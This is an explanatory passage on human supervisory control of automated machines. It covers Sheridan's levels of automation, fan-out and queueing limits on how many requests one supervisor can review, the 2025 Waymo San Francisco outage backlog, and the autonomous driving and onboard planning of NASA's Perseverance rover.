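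Moving and waiting is safe only if nothing important happens during the wait. If the block slips, the operator finds out too late to catch it. Sending the arm's forces back to the operator's hand makes matters worse. Sheridan explains in *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Telerobotics* that the delayed force pushes the same hand that is steering, which destabilizes the loop. A predictive display helps more by drawing a stick-figure arm over the delayed video and moving it immediately. This saves several waits, but the display can't show a slip that its model doesn't predict.

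### Closing the loop at the far end

Ferrell and Sheridan (1967) proposed in *IEEE Spectrum* that a computer at the remote end make limited decisions, supervised by a distant person. The fast loop would then run between the arm and this computer, with no transmission delay, and the person would send goals instead of movements. McCandlish (1966), in *A Computer Simulation Experiment of Supervisory Control of Remote Manipulation*, had already tested the idea and found some advantages on tasks that were hard to control directly. Sheridan points out that supervisory control also helps when there is no transmission delay, if an arm must react faster than a person can to avoid a collision or keep hold of an object.

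In the late 1970s, Sheridan's laboratory at MIT was developing a supervisory control system called SUPERMAN. To remove a nut from a bolt, the operator guided the robot arm to the nut once, recorded the position and entered a short program with labelled buttons. The arm gripped the nut, turned it 180 degrees and pulled. If the resistance exceeded a threshold set by the operator, the nut was still on the bolt, so the arm went back, let go and started another turn. Otherwise the nut was free and the program ended. The operator made no decision between turns, but could press a stop button or take over by pulling on the control arm.

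Sheridan's 1992 book on telerobotics defines supervisory control in a looser and a stricter sense. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005), a US Army report on air defence, quotes the looser one, in which operators are "continually programming and receiving information from a computer" that connects them to the process. A pilot whose stick sends signals to a flight computer would meet this definition but not the stricter one used so far, because they steer continuously instead of giving occasional instructions.

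The model has two computers. Sheridan (1984), in *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control*, separates them by a gap in time or in communication capacity. The human-interactive computer communicates with the person in human-oriented language. It takes commands and can also answer questions and give advice. The task-interactive computer controls the process through its own sensors and actuators. In the nut example, the buttons and program editor belong to the human-interactive computer, and the force test belongs to the task-interactive one. One human-interactive computer can serve many task-interactive ones, so one person can supervise several machines but must divide their attention among them.

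### The supervisor's five functions

Sheridan divides the supervisor's work into planning what to do, teaching the computer to do it, monitoring the result, intervening when something goes wrong, and learning from experience. His 1984 version lists failure detection as a separate, sixth function. Hawley and colleagues describe these functions as three nested loops. Monitoring leads to more monitoring. Intervention leads back to teaching, because the computer usually needs new instructions before it can continue. Learning leads back to planning.

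Suppose the arm has to remove several hundred nuts. The operator might look at the picture every 10 seconds. About every 20 minutes, a rusty nut jams, and the operator stops the arm and raises the force threshold. At the end of the day, the operator decides that cutting the rusty nuts would be quicker and changes the plan. In this invented case, the middle loop is 120 times slower than the inner one, and the outer loop, which runs once per 8-hour day, is 24 times slower than the middle one.

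Monitoring the arm more often helps the operator notice a jam sooner, but the picture of the jam and the command to stop still have to cross the link. If a jammed arm can break a bolt in two seconds and the round trip takes three, the bolt can break before the command arrives, even if the operator watches continuously. The operator therefore has to teach the remote computer to stop the arm by itself when the force gets too high.

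Computers can also take over parts of the slower loops. Sheridan (2020), in *Forty-five years of man-machine systems*, notes that artificial intelligence was already moving into planning and suggests that the last function left to people may be deciding what is good.

### Ten levels of automation

*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a report on remotely operated underwater vehicles, introduced a scale for how much of a decision the computer takes over. Sheridan later reworded the scale, and the table paraphrases his 1992 version as Hawley and colleagues reproduce it.

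| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of possible actions |
| 3 | Narrows the set to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one action |
| 5 | Carries out the suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked |
| 9 | Acts, and itself determines whether to inform the person |
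| 10 | Acts without regard to the person |

In the 1978 wording of level 6, the computer informs the person "in plenty of time to stop it". The 1992 version gives the person only "a restricted time to veto". The change matters for fast systems because a computer that allows half a second for a veto fits the 1992 wording but not the 1978 wording.

### Approval, veto and report

Let A be the time between when the computer chooses an action and when the action is due, and let r be the time a person needs to notice the choice, judge it and get an answer back. At level 5, the person can approve in time only if r is less than A. A veto at level 6 also requires r to be less than A, assuming the computer allows all of A for it. At level 7, the person needs no time before the action but can only repair its consequences.

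Levels 5 and 6 therefore require the same effort from someone who wants to judge every action. If the person doesn't answer in time, the system keeps waiting for approval at level 5 but acts without it at level 6. Level 5 is better for cutting an underwater vehicle's tether, which is irreversible and can usually wait. Level 6 is better for shutting down an overheating reactor, because waiting is more dangerous than acting.

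The next table assumes that a person needs about 0.3 seconds for a reflex, 20 seconds to judge an action on a screen they are already watching, and 5 minutes if they must first interrupt other work. These are round figures for illustration.

| Action due in | Approve first (level 5) | Act unless vetoed (level 6) | Act, then report (level 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | Only a reflex to an expected signal | Only a reflex; anything that needs thought goes ahead | Possible, if the action is reversible or within limits approved earlier |
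| 1 minute | Possible for someone already watching | Possible for someone already watching; others miss the chance | Possible, but more actions may follow before anyone reads the report |
| 1 hour | Possible, with time for a second opinion | Possible, with time for a second opinion | Possible, but rarely needed to save time |

Even the reflex in the top row comes too late over a link to the Moon. The bottom row assumes that requests are rare. A supervisor who spends 5 minutes on each request and does nothing else can handle 12 an hour. If 20 arrive in an hour, 8 go unreviewed, and those actions don't happen at level 5 but do at level 6. A level that works for one decision can therefore fail when requests arrive faster than one person can review them.

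A person who approves the rule instead of each action can still take an hour to consider what the machine does in a second. The SUPERMAN operator approved the force threshold in this way. The program as a whole ran at level 5 because it needed the operator's command to start, but each pull on the nut ran at level 7 or above, a difference that a single level for the whole system would have hidden.

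### Four functions instead of one scale

The original scale mostly describes how a system chooses and carries out actions, and leaves out how it gathers and interprets information. *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) therefore rates the automation of four functions separately: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and implementing the action. A medical monitor that measures heart rhythm, detects an abnormality and leaves the treatment to a doctor is highly automated in the first two functions and hardly at all in the last two.

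Automatic analysis can let designers keep human approval when time is short. If it cuts the time a supervisor needs from 5 minutes to 40 seconds, they can approve an action that is due in a minute. But the supervisor then judges a situation that the computer has already interpreted, so the faster approval may be a weaker check. Hawley and colleagues cite research by Mosier and Skitka on automation bias, in which reliance on automated decisions makes people less attentive to information that contradicts those decisions.

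The 2000 paper gives criteria for choosing a level of automation for each function, but does not prescribe the level. According to Hawley and colleagues, these criteria include the automation's reliability, the consequences of failure, and the effects on people's workload, situation awareness, trust and skills. The paper also says that keeping a person actively involved may be worthwhile even if full automation would perform better in theory.

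### Do levels describe joint work?

A more basic criticism is that people and machines rarely divide a task as neatly as the levels suggest. In *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*, Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues (2013) object to treating autonomy as a single quantity. A machine may be able to do a task without help but lack permission to start it, and the reverse also occurs. Capability also depends on the situation, so an arm that handles clean nuts without help may need constant attention with rusty ones.

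Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014), in *Coactive Design*, start from how the partners depend on each other. Each must be able to observe what the other is doing, predict what it will do next and influence it. In an earlier experiment with people and software agents moving blocks in a simulated world, Johnson and others found that more autonomy can eventually worsen a team's performance if designers neglect these dependencies. An agent that works alone needs fewer instructions from its partner, but the partner may no longer know what the agent is doing. The levels cover little of this, since levels 7 to 9 specify when a person hears about an action but not whether the report helps them anticipate the next one.

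Mica Endsley, a researcher on situation awareness, replied in *Level of Automation Forms a Key Aspect of Autonomy Design* (2018) that designers still have to decide how much the automation does, and that this choice affects people's awareness and workload. *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014), which combined 18 experiments, supports her position. More automation generally improved routine performance and reduced workload, but people coped worse when it failed, especially once it moved from analysing information to selecting actions. However, *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) did not find this trade-off among operators in a realistic nuclear control-room simulator. The levels are probably useful for stating design options, but a poor basis for predicting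 how a particular team will perform.

Sheridan and Verplank also distinguished between sharing control, when a person and a computer act at the same time, and trading it, when they take turns. In *A Topology of Shared Control Systems*, Abbink, Carlson and colleagues (2018) recommend trading when the person has enough time to resume the task and respond, since they can safely attend to something else until then. Where conditions can change too quickly for a handover, the paper favors sharing, for example through a steering wheel on which both driver and computer exert force. The driver can then feel which way the computer is steering before the car turns. Abbink and colleagues acknowledge that no solid evidence yet shows that sharing avoids the known problems of trading, partly because researchers have usually compared sharing with manual control instead.

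## How much one human supervisor can review

A person who needs 30 seconds to judge a request can easily supervise one machine that sends a request every ten minutes. Thirty such machines would send three requests a minute, but the person can answer only two. The number of machines one person can supervise depends on how often the machines need attention, how long each answer takes, and whether the supervisor still understands the situation when a request arrives.

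### Fan-out

Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, call the number of robots that one person can operate effectively at once the fan-out. The neglect tolerance, NT, is how long a robot keeps performing acceptably after the person turns to something else. The interaction effort, IE, is roughly how long the person then needs to get it working properly again. One robot takes up a fraction IE/(NT + IE) of the person's time, and the fan-out is the inverse of that fraction:

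FO = (NT + IE)/IE = NT/IE + 1

If a robot runs for 9 minutes and then needs 1 minute of attention, it takes a tenth of the person's time, so the fan-out is 10. A car with a human driver has almost no neglect tolerance, and its fan-out is about 1.

A longer neglect tolerance isn't always an improvement. A slower robot takes longer to reach the next obstacle, so the person can ignore it for longer, but it gets less done. A robot that accepted its instructions in formal logic might run alone for hours, but writing the instructions might take more time than the robot saved.

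Interaction effort includes choosing which robot to help, understanding its situation, planning what it should do and giving the command. Olsen and Goodrich suspect that understanding the situation limits fan-out the most, however capable the robots are. Software can choose the next robot for the operator, but a poor rule may make things worse. For example, a rule that always picks the robot with the least progress will keep returning the operator to a robot with a broken wheel that the operator ought to abandon.

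Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, tested the idea with simulated robots searching mazes. They first measured neglect tolerance by giving a robot a random goal and timing how long it made progress. The measurement overestimated how long people left robots alone, because people redirected them before they got stuck and often didn't trust them with distant goals. They therefore used activity time (AT) instead, which runs from one command until the robot stops or receives another. The formula becomes FO = AT/IT, where IT is interaction time.

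Interaction time is mostly thinking, which nobody can time directly, so the formula was tested indirectly. Three kinds of robot had the same controls, so AT/FO should be the same for all three if the formula holds. Eight people raced to find 10 hidden targets with 18 robots, for cash prizes because some paid volunteers in earlier trials had made little effort. The simplest robots stopped at any obstacle, others bounced off obstacles, and the most capable planned a route around whatever they could sense nearby. On average, people kept 1.5, 2.9 and 5.1 robots moving, respectively. The calculated interaction effort (AT/FO) was 3.1, 2.8 and 2.9, with no statistically significant difference.

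Other results also fit. In mazes with fewer obstacles, people kept 9.1 of the planning robots moving. On a smaller display that required scrolling, the calculated effort rose by 25 to 46%. But when the bouncing robots ran five times as fast, fan-out fell from 4.4 to 1.6 and effort fell from 3.5 to 2.5, although the controls hadn't changed. Olsen and Wood attribute the drop in effort to people spending less time monitoring robots and switching between them when fewer are active. If so, every additional robot makes each interaction a little longer, and a formula with a constant interaction time overestimates fan-out for large fleets. Support for the main result is also fairly weak, because it rests on finding no difference among eight people.

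*Fan-Out Revisited* (2025) found that the two most common fan-out formulas both overestimate how many robots one operator can supervise. It separates how long a robot can work alone from how long its operator believes it can. Suppose the robot can run for 9 minutes but its operator returns after 4. The fan-out is then 5 instead of 10, and better software won't raise it until the operator trusts the robot.

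### When machines have to wait

The original formula assumes that the person is available as soon as a robot needs help. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, add a waiting time, WT:

FO = NT/(IT + WT) + 1

If each robot in the example waits 2 minutes for its minute of attention, the fan-out drops from 10 to 4.

They measured the waits in an experiment with 12 people, most of whom had military or flying experience. Each supervised four simulated military drones through two half-hour missions, one with 7 events that required a new plan and one with 13. The drones flew themselves while the person monitored their schedules, changed routes and, in most versions of the software, gave the commands to arm and fire. Three people used each of the four versions. One showed the schedule as a table and another as a timeline. A third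 added warnings of busy periods and suggestions for avoiding them. The last armed and fired automatically unless the person vetoed the action within 30 seconds, which is level 6 on Sheridan's scale.

Once a person turned to a drone with a problem, they took 81.5 seconds on average to resolve it. A drone that queued while the person dealt with another waited 35 seconds. A drone waited 263.7 seconds on average when it needed help and the person hadn't noticed. These unnoticed problems accounted for 63% of all waiting in the easier mission and 72% in the harder one.

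Including the waits reduced the predicted fan-out in the harder mission by 36% even for the version of the software that needed only vetoes, and by up to 67% for the others. People who received suggestions became so absorbed in perfecting the schedule that they missed other problems, and long queues formed late in the mission. Cummings and Mitchell acknowledge that comparisons between versions are shaky, with three people per version. The size of the unnoticed waits is more informative, because it implies that a faster way to answer requests would have removed only a small part of the delay.

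### A queue of reviews

A reviewer who notices every request immediately can still fall far behind. Suppose that one reviewer takes 30 seconds per request on average and requests arrive every 40 seconds on average. The reviewer is busy 75% of the time, yet the mean delay from request to answer is 120 seconds. The standard formula for such a queue is

W = s/(1 − ρ), where ρ = s/a

Here W is the mean delay including the review, s is the mean review time, a is the mean time between requests, and ρ is the share of time the reviewer is busy.

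| Mean time between requests | Reviewer busy | Mean delay | Requests that take over 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 seconds | 25% | 40 seconds | under 0.1% |
| 60 seconds | 50% | 60 seconds | 0.7% |
| 43 seconds | 70% | 100 seconds | 5% |
| 40 seconds | 75% | 120 seconds | 8% |
| 32 seconds | 94% | 480 seconds | 54% |
| 30 seconds or less | 100% | grows without limit | eventually nearly all |

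Requests queue when several arrive close together or a review runs long, and the reviewer can't use earlier quiet spells to get ahead. The formula assumes a single reviewer who answers requests in order of arrival, requests that arrive randomly and independently and never expire, and exponentially distributed review times. If every review took exactly 30 seconds, the mean delays for requests arriving every 40 and 32 seconds on average would be 75 and 255 seconds instead of 120 and 480. If requests also arrived at regular intervals, none would have to wait for the reviewer.

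When a reviewer is near full load, a slight slowdown makes delays much longer. With requests every 32 seconds, a reviewer who slows from 30 to 31 seconds per request doubles the mean delay, from 8 minutes to more than 16. At the original pace, a second reviewer would cut the delay to about 38 seconds. People may well slow down under this load, since Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which operators performed significantly worse when they were busy more than 70% of the time. A reviewer can also keep up by approving requests without reading them, a known risk with AI agents.

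The queue also changes the drift bound, the longest safe interval between corrections, because the supervisor's reaction time in that formula has to include the time each request spends waiting in the queue. A reviewer who judges each request in 30 seconds may therefore have a reaction time of 8 minutes.

### Supervisors who have lost track

In all these formulas, one person can supervise more machines when each machine sends fewer requests. But a person who seldom intervenes may know too little about the situation when a request comes. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* credits Endsley and Kiris (1995) with the concern that automation leaves people "out of the loop", with less awareness of the situation and weaker manual skills, so that they perform badly when they have to take over.

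Endsley and Kiris studied a navigation task in which people made decisions with help from an expert system, a program that gives advice from stored rules. When the system failed, people took longer to decide, and the slowdown was associated with low situation awareness. The amount of awareness they lost depended considerably on how much control they had kept while the system worked. The explanations include lapses of attention, too much trust in the system, less feedback, and the change from actively working on a problem to passively watching the system's solution.

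Partial automation might therefore keep people involved. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) tested several ways of dividing work between a person and a computer in a changing control task that included automation failures. While the automation worked, people benefited most from having the computer carry out the chosen actions, but this arrangement made recovery harder after a failure.

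*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* describes the idea that a medium degree of automation is generally best as a common assumption, and reports that the few systematic studies had mixed results. But if people cope worse with failures as automation increases, as Onnasch and colleagues found, it is risky to calculate a fan-out from normal operation and rely on the same person in an emergency.

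Having too little to do is a problem even for motivated people. Hawley and colleagues cite research showing that people struggle to watch for more than about half an hour when little happens on a display. Designers often respond by making operators keep a log, but operators can fill it in without thinking about what the entries mean. Supervisors may therefore be unable to use the spare capacity they appear to have.

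A 2019 meta-analysis by Zhang and colleagues combined 129 studies of how quickly drivers take back control from automated vehicles and found a mean take-over time of slightly under 3 seconds. Drivers took over sooner in urgent situations and later when they were holding a phone or doing another task that required looking away from the road.

Drivers took over in three seconds on average, while drone problems went unnoticed for about four minutes. The tasks are very different, but much of the gap probably arises because most of the driving experiments used a signal to prompt the driver, whereas the drone operators often had to discover the problem themselves. The driving figure is also a poor measure of the quality of the response, since a driver can grab the wheel in three seconds without yet knowing whether the next lane is free. Because the figure is an average, a car that allows exactly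 three seconds leaves many drivers too little time.

### Rules that limit reliance on operators

Some industries have turned such limits into design rules. Process plants widely use two documents on alarms: EEMUA 191, a guide from a British association of equipment users, and ISA-18.2, a standard from the International Society of Automation. Both treat about one alarm every ten minutes as an acceptable long-run average for one operator. ISA-18.2 sets the most an operator can manage at around two every ten minutes and calls more than ten in ten minutes an alarm flood.

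These targets can be more demanding than they look, because an alarm often requires a diagnosis, a change to the plant and a check that the change worked. If that takes 5 minutes, one alarm every ten minutes takes up half of an operator's time, compared with 5% if each alarm took 30 seconds. Two alarms every ten minutes would leave no time for other work.

Nuclear regulation sets a minimum time before a safety analysis may count on operator action. The American standard ANSI/ANS-58.8 gives criteria for how much time designers must allow for operators to respond. Several countries have used a simpler 30-minute rule, under which automatic systems must be able to control an accident for the first half hour. Operators may act sooner, but the safety case can't depend on it.

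The level in the tank from the earlier sections can cross its 10 cm margin in 20 minutes, so under a 30-minute rule the designer would have to increase the margin to at least 15 cm or install an automatic shut-off. Training the operator to respond in 5 minutes would not satisfy the rule.

### The San Francisco power outage

The queue formula fails badly when one event triggers many requests at once. This happened to Waymo, a driverless taxi service, on 20 December 2025, when a power failure in San Francisco affected as many as 130,000 customers and switched off traffic lights at major intersections. According to Bloomberg's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025), videos showed several Waymo cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

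Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains what went wrong during the Saturday outage. The company's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation before they proceed. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and a spike in requests created a backlog. In some cases, the delayed answers added to the congestion. Waymo attributed the citywide gridlock mainly to the scale of the outage and the number of disabled lights.

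This is the company's own account, and it doesn't say how many requests there were, how many people answered them or how long the delays lasted. The figure of 7,000 is for crossings, not requests. Still, Waymo had little reason to invent a backlog, and a made-up example shows how easily one can form. Suppose a team can answer two requests a minute and normally receives one. An outage raises the rate to four a minute for an hour. By the end of that hour, 120 requests are waiting, and a car that sends a new one waits an hour for an answer. After the rate returns to normal, the team needs two more hours to clear the backlog. Requests still average only about 1.1 a minute over the whole day, so anyone looking only at the daily average would think the team had plenty of spare capacity.

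According to an analysis from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, some robotaxis were also blocking others, so freeing one car might first require moving another. Remote assistance that handles each car separately may struggle with this. Answering requests in order of arrival could waste time on a car that has permission to go but no room to move.

During the outage, Waymo paused its service in the area, directed its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to their depots in waves. Afterwards it began updating the whole fleet's software to give the cars information about regional outages, so that they can cross dark intersections more decisively. It said it had introduced the confirmation requests out of caution early in its deployment and was now adapting them to its current scale. It also promised better emergency procedures and updated training for first responders. The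 steps it announced did not include more people to answer requests.

In control terms, Waymo enlarged its cars' operating envelope. This makes sense if most of the requests were the same question, because one piece of information about the outage can answer it for every car. A larger staff would have stood idle on most days and might still have been too small for a citywide failure. However, people will now check fewer individual crossings. Waymo didn't say how often a confirmation check had changed what a car did, which would have shown how much safety the checks provided.

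In the next emergency, the problems may also vary more from car to car. Philip Koopman, an expert on autonomous vehicles at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should require some proof that Waymo can handle an earthquake. After an earthquake, one car might face a fallen power line and another a cracked bridge, and a single update about dark traffic lights wouldn't help with either.

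## Mars rovers and the daily command cycle

Dozens of engineers plan for a single Mars rover, and they can usually send it commands only once per Martian day, or sol, which lasts about 24 hours and 40 minutes. Contact has to fit into scheduled communication passes, and each plan takes hours to prepare. Signal delay is a smaller constraint. Mars is 225 million km away on average, so a radio signal takes about 12.5 minutes each way, which would allow dozens of exchanges per sol. Because commands arrive so rarely, NASA's Perseverance, which landed in Jezero Crater in February 2021, must do most of its steering itself. By 11 October 2026 it had driven 45.22 km, according to Universe Today's *The Perseverance Rover Reaches Another Milestone*, slightly more than any earlier vehicle on another world.

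### One planning cycle

The cycle starts when data from the last drive arrive. The radio link can't carry everything in time, so the rover sends fault reports and pictures of its new surroundings first. Rankin, Del Sesto and colleagues, in *Perseverance Rapid Traverse Campaign*, describe how an analyst then makes a "Go" or "No-Go" decision on whether the rover may drive again. The analyst checks whether a fault cut the drive short, whether all the wheels are on the ground, and whether the pictures show a hazard near or under the rover. Questions about how well the drive went, such as where the wheels slipped, come second and may have to wait for more data.

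The team then chooses activities that fit the sol. The motors must be warm before a drive, the Sun must be high enough to stay out of the navigation cameras' view, and the rover normally stands still while it communicates. Even in a month devoted to driving, planners never had more than 4.25 hours of driving time in a sol.

Next, specialists called rover planners sketch the drive on a three-dimensional terrain model built from rover and orbital images. For up to the first 30 m, where the images are good, they often choose the exact path. Beyond that, they set waypoints about 120 m apart and let the rover choose the path between them. Software converts the sketch into commands, which can run to thousands of lines for complex activities (Verma, Hartman and colleagues, 2022, *First 210 solar days of Mars 2020 Perseverance Robotic Operations*). The planners simulate the drive, and other tools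 check the commands against the mission's flight rules, which restrict unsafe uses of the rover. Then the team sends the plan to Mars.

The plan contains both setpoints (the waypoints) and limits. Planners draw keep-in and keep-out zones on the map because the onboard software recognizes hazards only by their shape. It detects large rocks and steep slopes but, as NASA explains, not sand.

### Planning without a fresh report

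The team plans five days a week, so a Friday plan usually covers three sols. They draw a route long enough for the whole weekend, sometimes over 1 km, and each sol the rover drives as far as time allows. The rover stores the number of the current leg in permanent memory and resumes from there on the next sol.

Reports can also arrive too late on working days. Because a sol is longer than an Earth day, the rover's afternoon drifts through the team's office hours. In some weeks, the data from one drive arrive after the next planning shift. If planners waited for the data in those weeks, the rover could drive only every other sol. In 2022 the team introduced "opportunistic extension" drives, in which planners resend the previous route with extra waypoints at the end. The counter makes the rover skip the legs it has already completed.

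The team first did this over sols 407 to 409, in April 2022. They planned sol 408 without data from sol 407, and sol 409 with data from sol 407 but not from sol 408. The rover covered 699.9 m over the three sols, then a record for driving without human input on the path.

Old data is less harmful here than it was for the tank operator, because a waypoint is a fixed place on the map and remains a sensible target wherever the rover has stopped. However, the health check for the sol 409 plan was still out of date, so the analyst could confirm only that the rover had been fine two drives earlier.

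### From waypoints to wheels

Between waypoints, the rover plans about a metre at a time. Its stereo cameras supply a height map of the ground within 30 m. *Perseverance smashes autonomous driving record on Mars* (2026) describes how the software assesses about 1,700 possible paths, typically up to 6 m long, and ranks them by factors such as travel time and roughness. The software runs its most computationally demanding calculation, a collision check, only on the handful of highest-ranked paths. This check calculates where each wheel could end up, given the expected slip on that slope, and rejects a path if a wheel might drop too far or the rover's belly might come too close to the ground.

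The rover follows the chosen path as a series of arcs. For each arc, the steering motors set the curve and the drive motors turn until at least half the wheels have completed a precomputed rotation. This rotation is calculated for ideal flat ground, so the loop can't detect a wheel that spins without moving the rover. Visual odometry detects this slip by tracking terrain features from one stereo image to the next and calculating how far the rover has actually moved.

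Faster checks run at the same time. *Robotic Operations During Perseverance's First Extended Mission* (Verma, Maimone and colleagues) gives the rate of the tilt check, and *Roving on the Edge* (Maimone, Verma and colleagues, 2026) gives the rate of the motor readings.

| Loop | What it does | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Team on Earth | Sets waypoints, zones and limits | Usually at most once per sol |
| Path choice | Picks the next arc | About once per metre |
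| Visual odometry | Measures position and slip | About once per metre |
| Tilt check | Stops the rover if it tilts past a limit, long set at 25° | 8 times a second |
| Motor monitoring | Stops a motor that draws too much current for too long | 64 readings a second |

At its top speed of 4.2 cm per second, the rover takes about 24 seconds to travel a metre, enough time for 190 tilt checks. A three-hour drive of 200 m involves around 200 path choices and 86,400 tilt checks, all under one plan from Earth.

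Earlier rovers had similar software but much slower computers. Opportunity and Curiosity paused for about two minutes at each step of an autonomous drive, and their teams used this mode for less than 7% of the distance. Perseverance has a second computer with a dedicated image-processing chip and can usually calculate while moving, so its autonomous driving is nearly as fast as following a path sent from Earth.

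### Five kilometres in a month

In March 2022 the team wanted to reach an ancient river delta as quickly as possible. The straight route was 2.4 km long but crossed sand ripples and rocky outcrops, where the planners expected to cover less than 50 m on many sols. They chose a 4.8 km route around this area because the onboard navigation could drive the rover 200 to 250 m per sol on that route.

The rapid traverse campaign took 31 sols. The rover covered 5,063.4 m in 24 drives, farther than it had driven in the previous 13 months, and the onboard software planned 94.8% of the campaign's distance. The planners had forecast 22 drives. All but two of the drives ended because the allotted driving time ran out. One of those two ended on sol 390, when a software bug reset the computer mid-drive. The reset led to the campaign's only "No-Go" for driving, and the team lost the next four sols.

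The 94.8% figure is close to a best case, because Rankin and colleagues worked on the campaign themselves and had picked a route that suited the software. The figure for the whole mission depends on what counts as autonomous. Maimone and colleagues put it at over 90% of the 42.3 km that the team had commanded by December 2025, but they attribute only 75% to the mode in which the rover finds its own way around obstacles. The larger figure apparently also includes stretches where the rover mapped the terrain but still followed the path sent from Earth, since Verma and colleagues count those as autonomous.

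From 20 March to 24 May 2024, the software repeatedly failed to find a safe path through steeper and rockier ground. People had to plan the drives instead, each only as far as they could see, and progress averaged 43 m per sol, compared with 130 m on autonomous drives.

The team's own limits caused part of the trouble. For the first three years, the software had rejected any path with a tilt above 16°. The team raised this planning limit to 20° and later, after thousands of simulated drives, to 24°. It also cut the required clearance under the belly from 25 to 20 cm, but did not change the separate 25° limit that stops a rover already in motion. In the weeks that followed, no further drive ended for lack of a path, although several stopped early because the wheels slipped too much on the steep ground.

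### The Purgatory ripple

Slip had caused far more serious trouble on 26 April 2005, when Opportunity began a drive of about 90 m across a plain of low sand ripples. After about 40 m, its wheels sank into a ripple and lost their grip. They kept turning until they had completed the rotations for the whole drive, which dug the rover in. The team named the ripple Purgatory, rehearsed an escape with a test rover in a sandbox, and freed Opportunity on 4 June.

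Nothing in the wheel control had failed. Its controlled variable was the rotation of the wheels, and that reached its setpoint. Slip is the fraction of wheel travel that doesn't move the rover, or

slip = 1 − (distance covered)/(distance the wheels turned)

Slip was close to 1 over the last 50 m of the commanded drive. Opportunity could already measure slip by visual odometry, but the process was slow and the team had not made the drive depend on it. The upper layer had specified a distance but set no limit on slip.

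Afterwards the planners added slip checks. The rover periodically compared its measured movement with its wheel rotation and ended the drive if the slip was above a limit. With a check every 10 m, for example, the wheels would have spun in the ripple for roughly 10 m instead of 50.

This check is routine on Perseverance, which has used visual odometry for over 99% of its driving. Autonomous drives used to stop at 60% slip, but the team now allows up to 80% on steep slopes with few obstacles. The science team gave up on one site of scientific interest because slip exceeded 94% on slopes of around 20°.

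The check needs ground with visible features. In late 2024 the rover reached ground with so few that visual odometry failed 34 times within 75 m, and two drives stopped early. For the next drive, on 3 December, planners switched off the usual response to such failures and required only one successful measurement every 20 m. Maimone and colleagues explain that, by its mechanical specifications, the rover can still free itself after its wheels have turned for 20 m without progress. This limit is the drift bound from an earlier section, measured in metres of wheel travel instead of minutes. The ground had also proved firm, so the rover was unlikely to get stuck as one had at Purgatory.

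### Rescheduling on board

Until October 2023, the team on Earth fixed the start time of each activity. Nobody can predict exactly how long a drive will take or how cold a motor will be, so the team added generous margins, and the rover often sat idle with its computer on and its battery draining. *Trusted AI on Mars* (Chien, 2025) describes the Onboard Planner, which moves these timing decisions to the rover. People still choose the activities and the rules for when each may run, and the planner decides when to start them, when to heat the motors and when to put the rover to sleep.

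The onboard planner recalculates the schedule when the rover wakes up and when an activity fails or ends earlier or later than expected by more than a set amount. It also recalculates every hour while the rover is awake, so it combines event-triggering with a maximum interval. If a series of pictures finishes early, the drive after it can start early too. If the pictures take too long, they could push the drive past its latest permitted start. The team can prevent this by setting a cutoff time for the pictures, but only if it foresees the conflict.

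Software planned a spacecraft's activities in 1999, during NASA's short Remote Agent experiment, but Perseverance depends on its planner every sol. The engineers began work on the planner in 2016 and kept its method simple. It adds activities to the schedule one at a time and never moves those it has already placed. It may therefore miss the best schedule, but the engineers could prove that it always finishes its calculation. They also left out a feature that would have adapted the time reserved for rescheduling, because the gain didn't justify the extra complexity and testing.

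Testing began in October 2021. Each rescheduling can change the course of the sol, so the engineers could not test every possible outcome. They mostly tested one capability at a time, then added whole scenarios adapted from plans the rover had already carried out. They rehearsed on a duplicate rover on Earth in July and November 2022. Three cautious trials on Mars followed between May and July 2023, then a final rehearsal in August. More than 150 staff completed training before regular use began on 5 October 2023.

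By 25 September 2025, the planner had run 384 plans over 656 sols and rescheduled 10,688 times, or about 28 times for each plan sent from Earth. People can also list optional activities that run only if enough time and energy are left. Over some 300 sols, 96% of these went ahead, adding about 7.7% to the planned work. Chien, who helped develop the planner, calls that analysis informal, so the gain is uncertain. The evidence of reliability is more persuasive, because very few anomalies occurred in two years and none made the team return to the old method.

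### Losing track of position

Visual odometry makes a small error at each step, and the errors add up. JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Now Autonomously Pinpoints Its Location on Mars* (2026) reports that on long drives the rover's estimate of its position can be wrong by up to 35 m. Planners mark the keep-out zones on an orbital map, so an error in the rover's estimated position also causes an error in where it locates the zones.

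The software allows for this by enlarging the keep-out zones and shrinking the keep-in zones as the uncertainty grows. This is like the safety margin around the robot's path in the maze, except that the margin widens with distance. Suppose each keep-out zone expands by 5 m on every side for every 100 m of driving. A 40 m gap between two zones then closes after 400 m, even though the ground hasn't changed.

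Something similar happened on the third sol of a weekend plan during the rapid traverse campaign. The route led between two craters, and the planners had drawn keep-out zones around both rims. The rover had driven 469.8 m since the start of the plan when the enlarged zones blocked the gap and it stopped. The planners had expected this. They located the rover with new images, reset its position uncertainty to zero and sent it through the gap.

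People locate the rover by matching a panorama from its cameras with orbital images, which can take a day or more. A program called Mars Global Localization now does this on board in about two minutes and finds the rover's position to within about 25 cm. JPL tested it on data from 264 earlier stops, and it found the right place every time.

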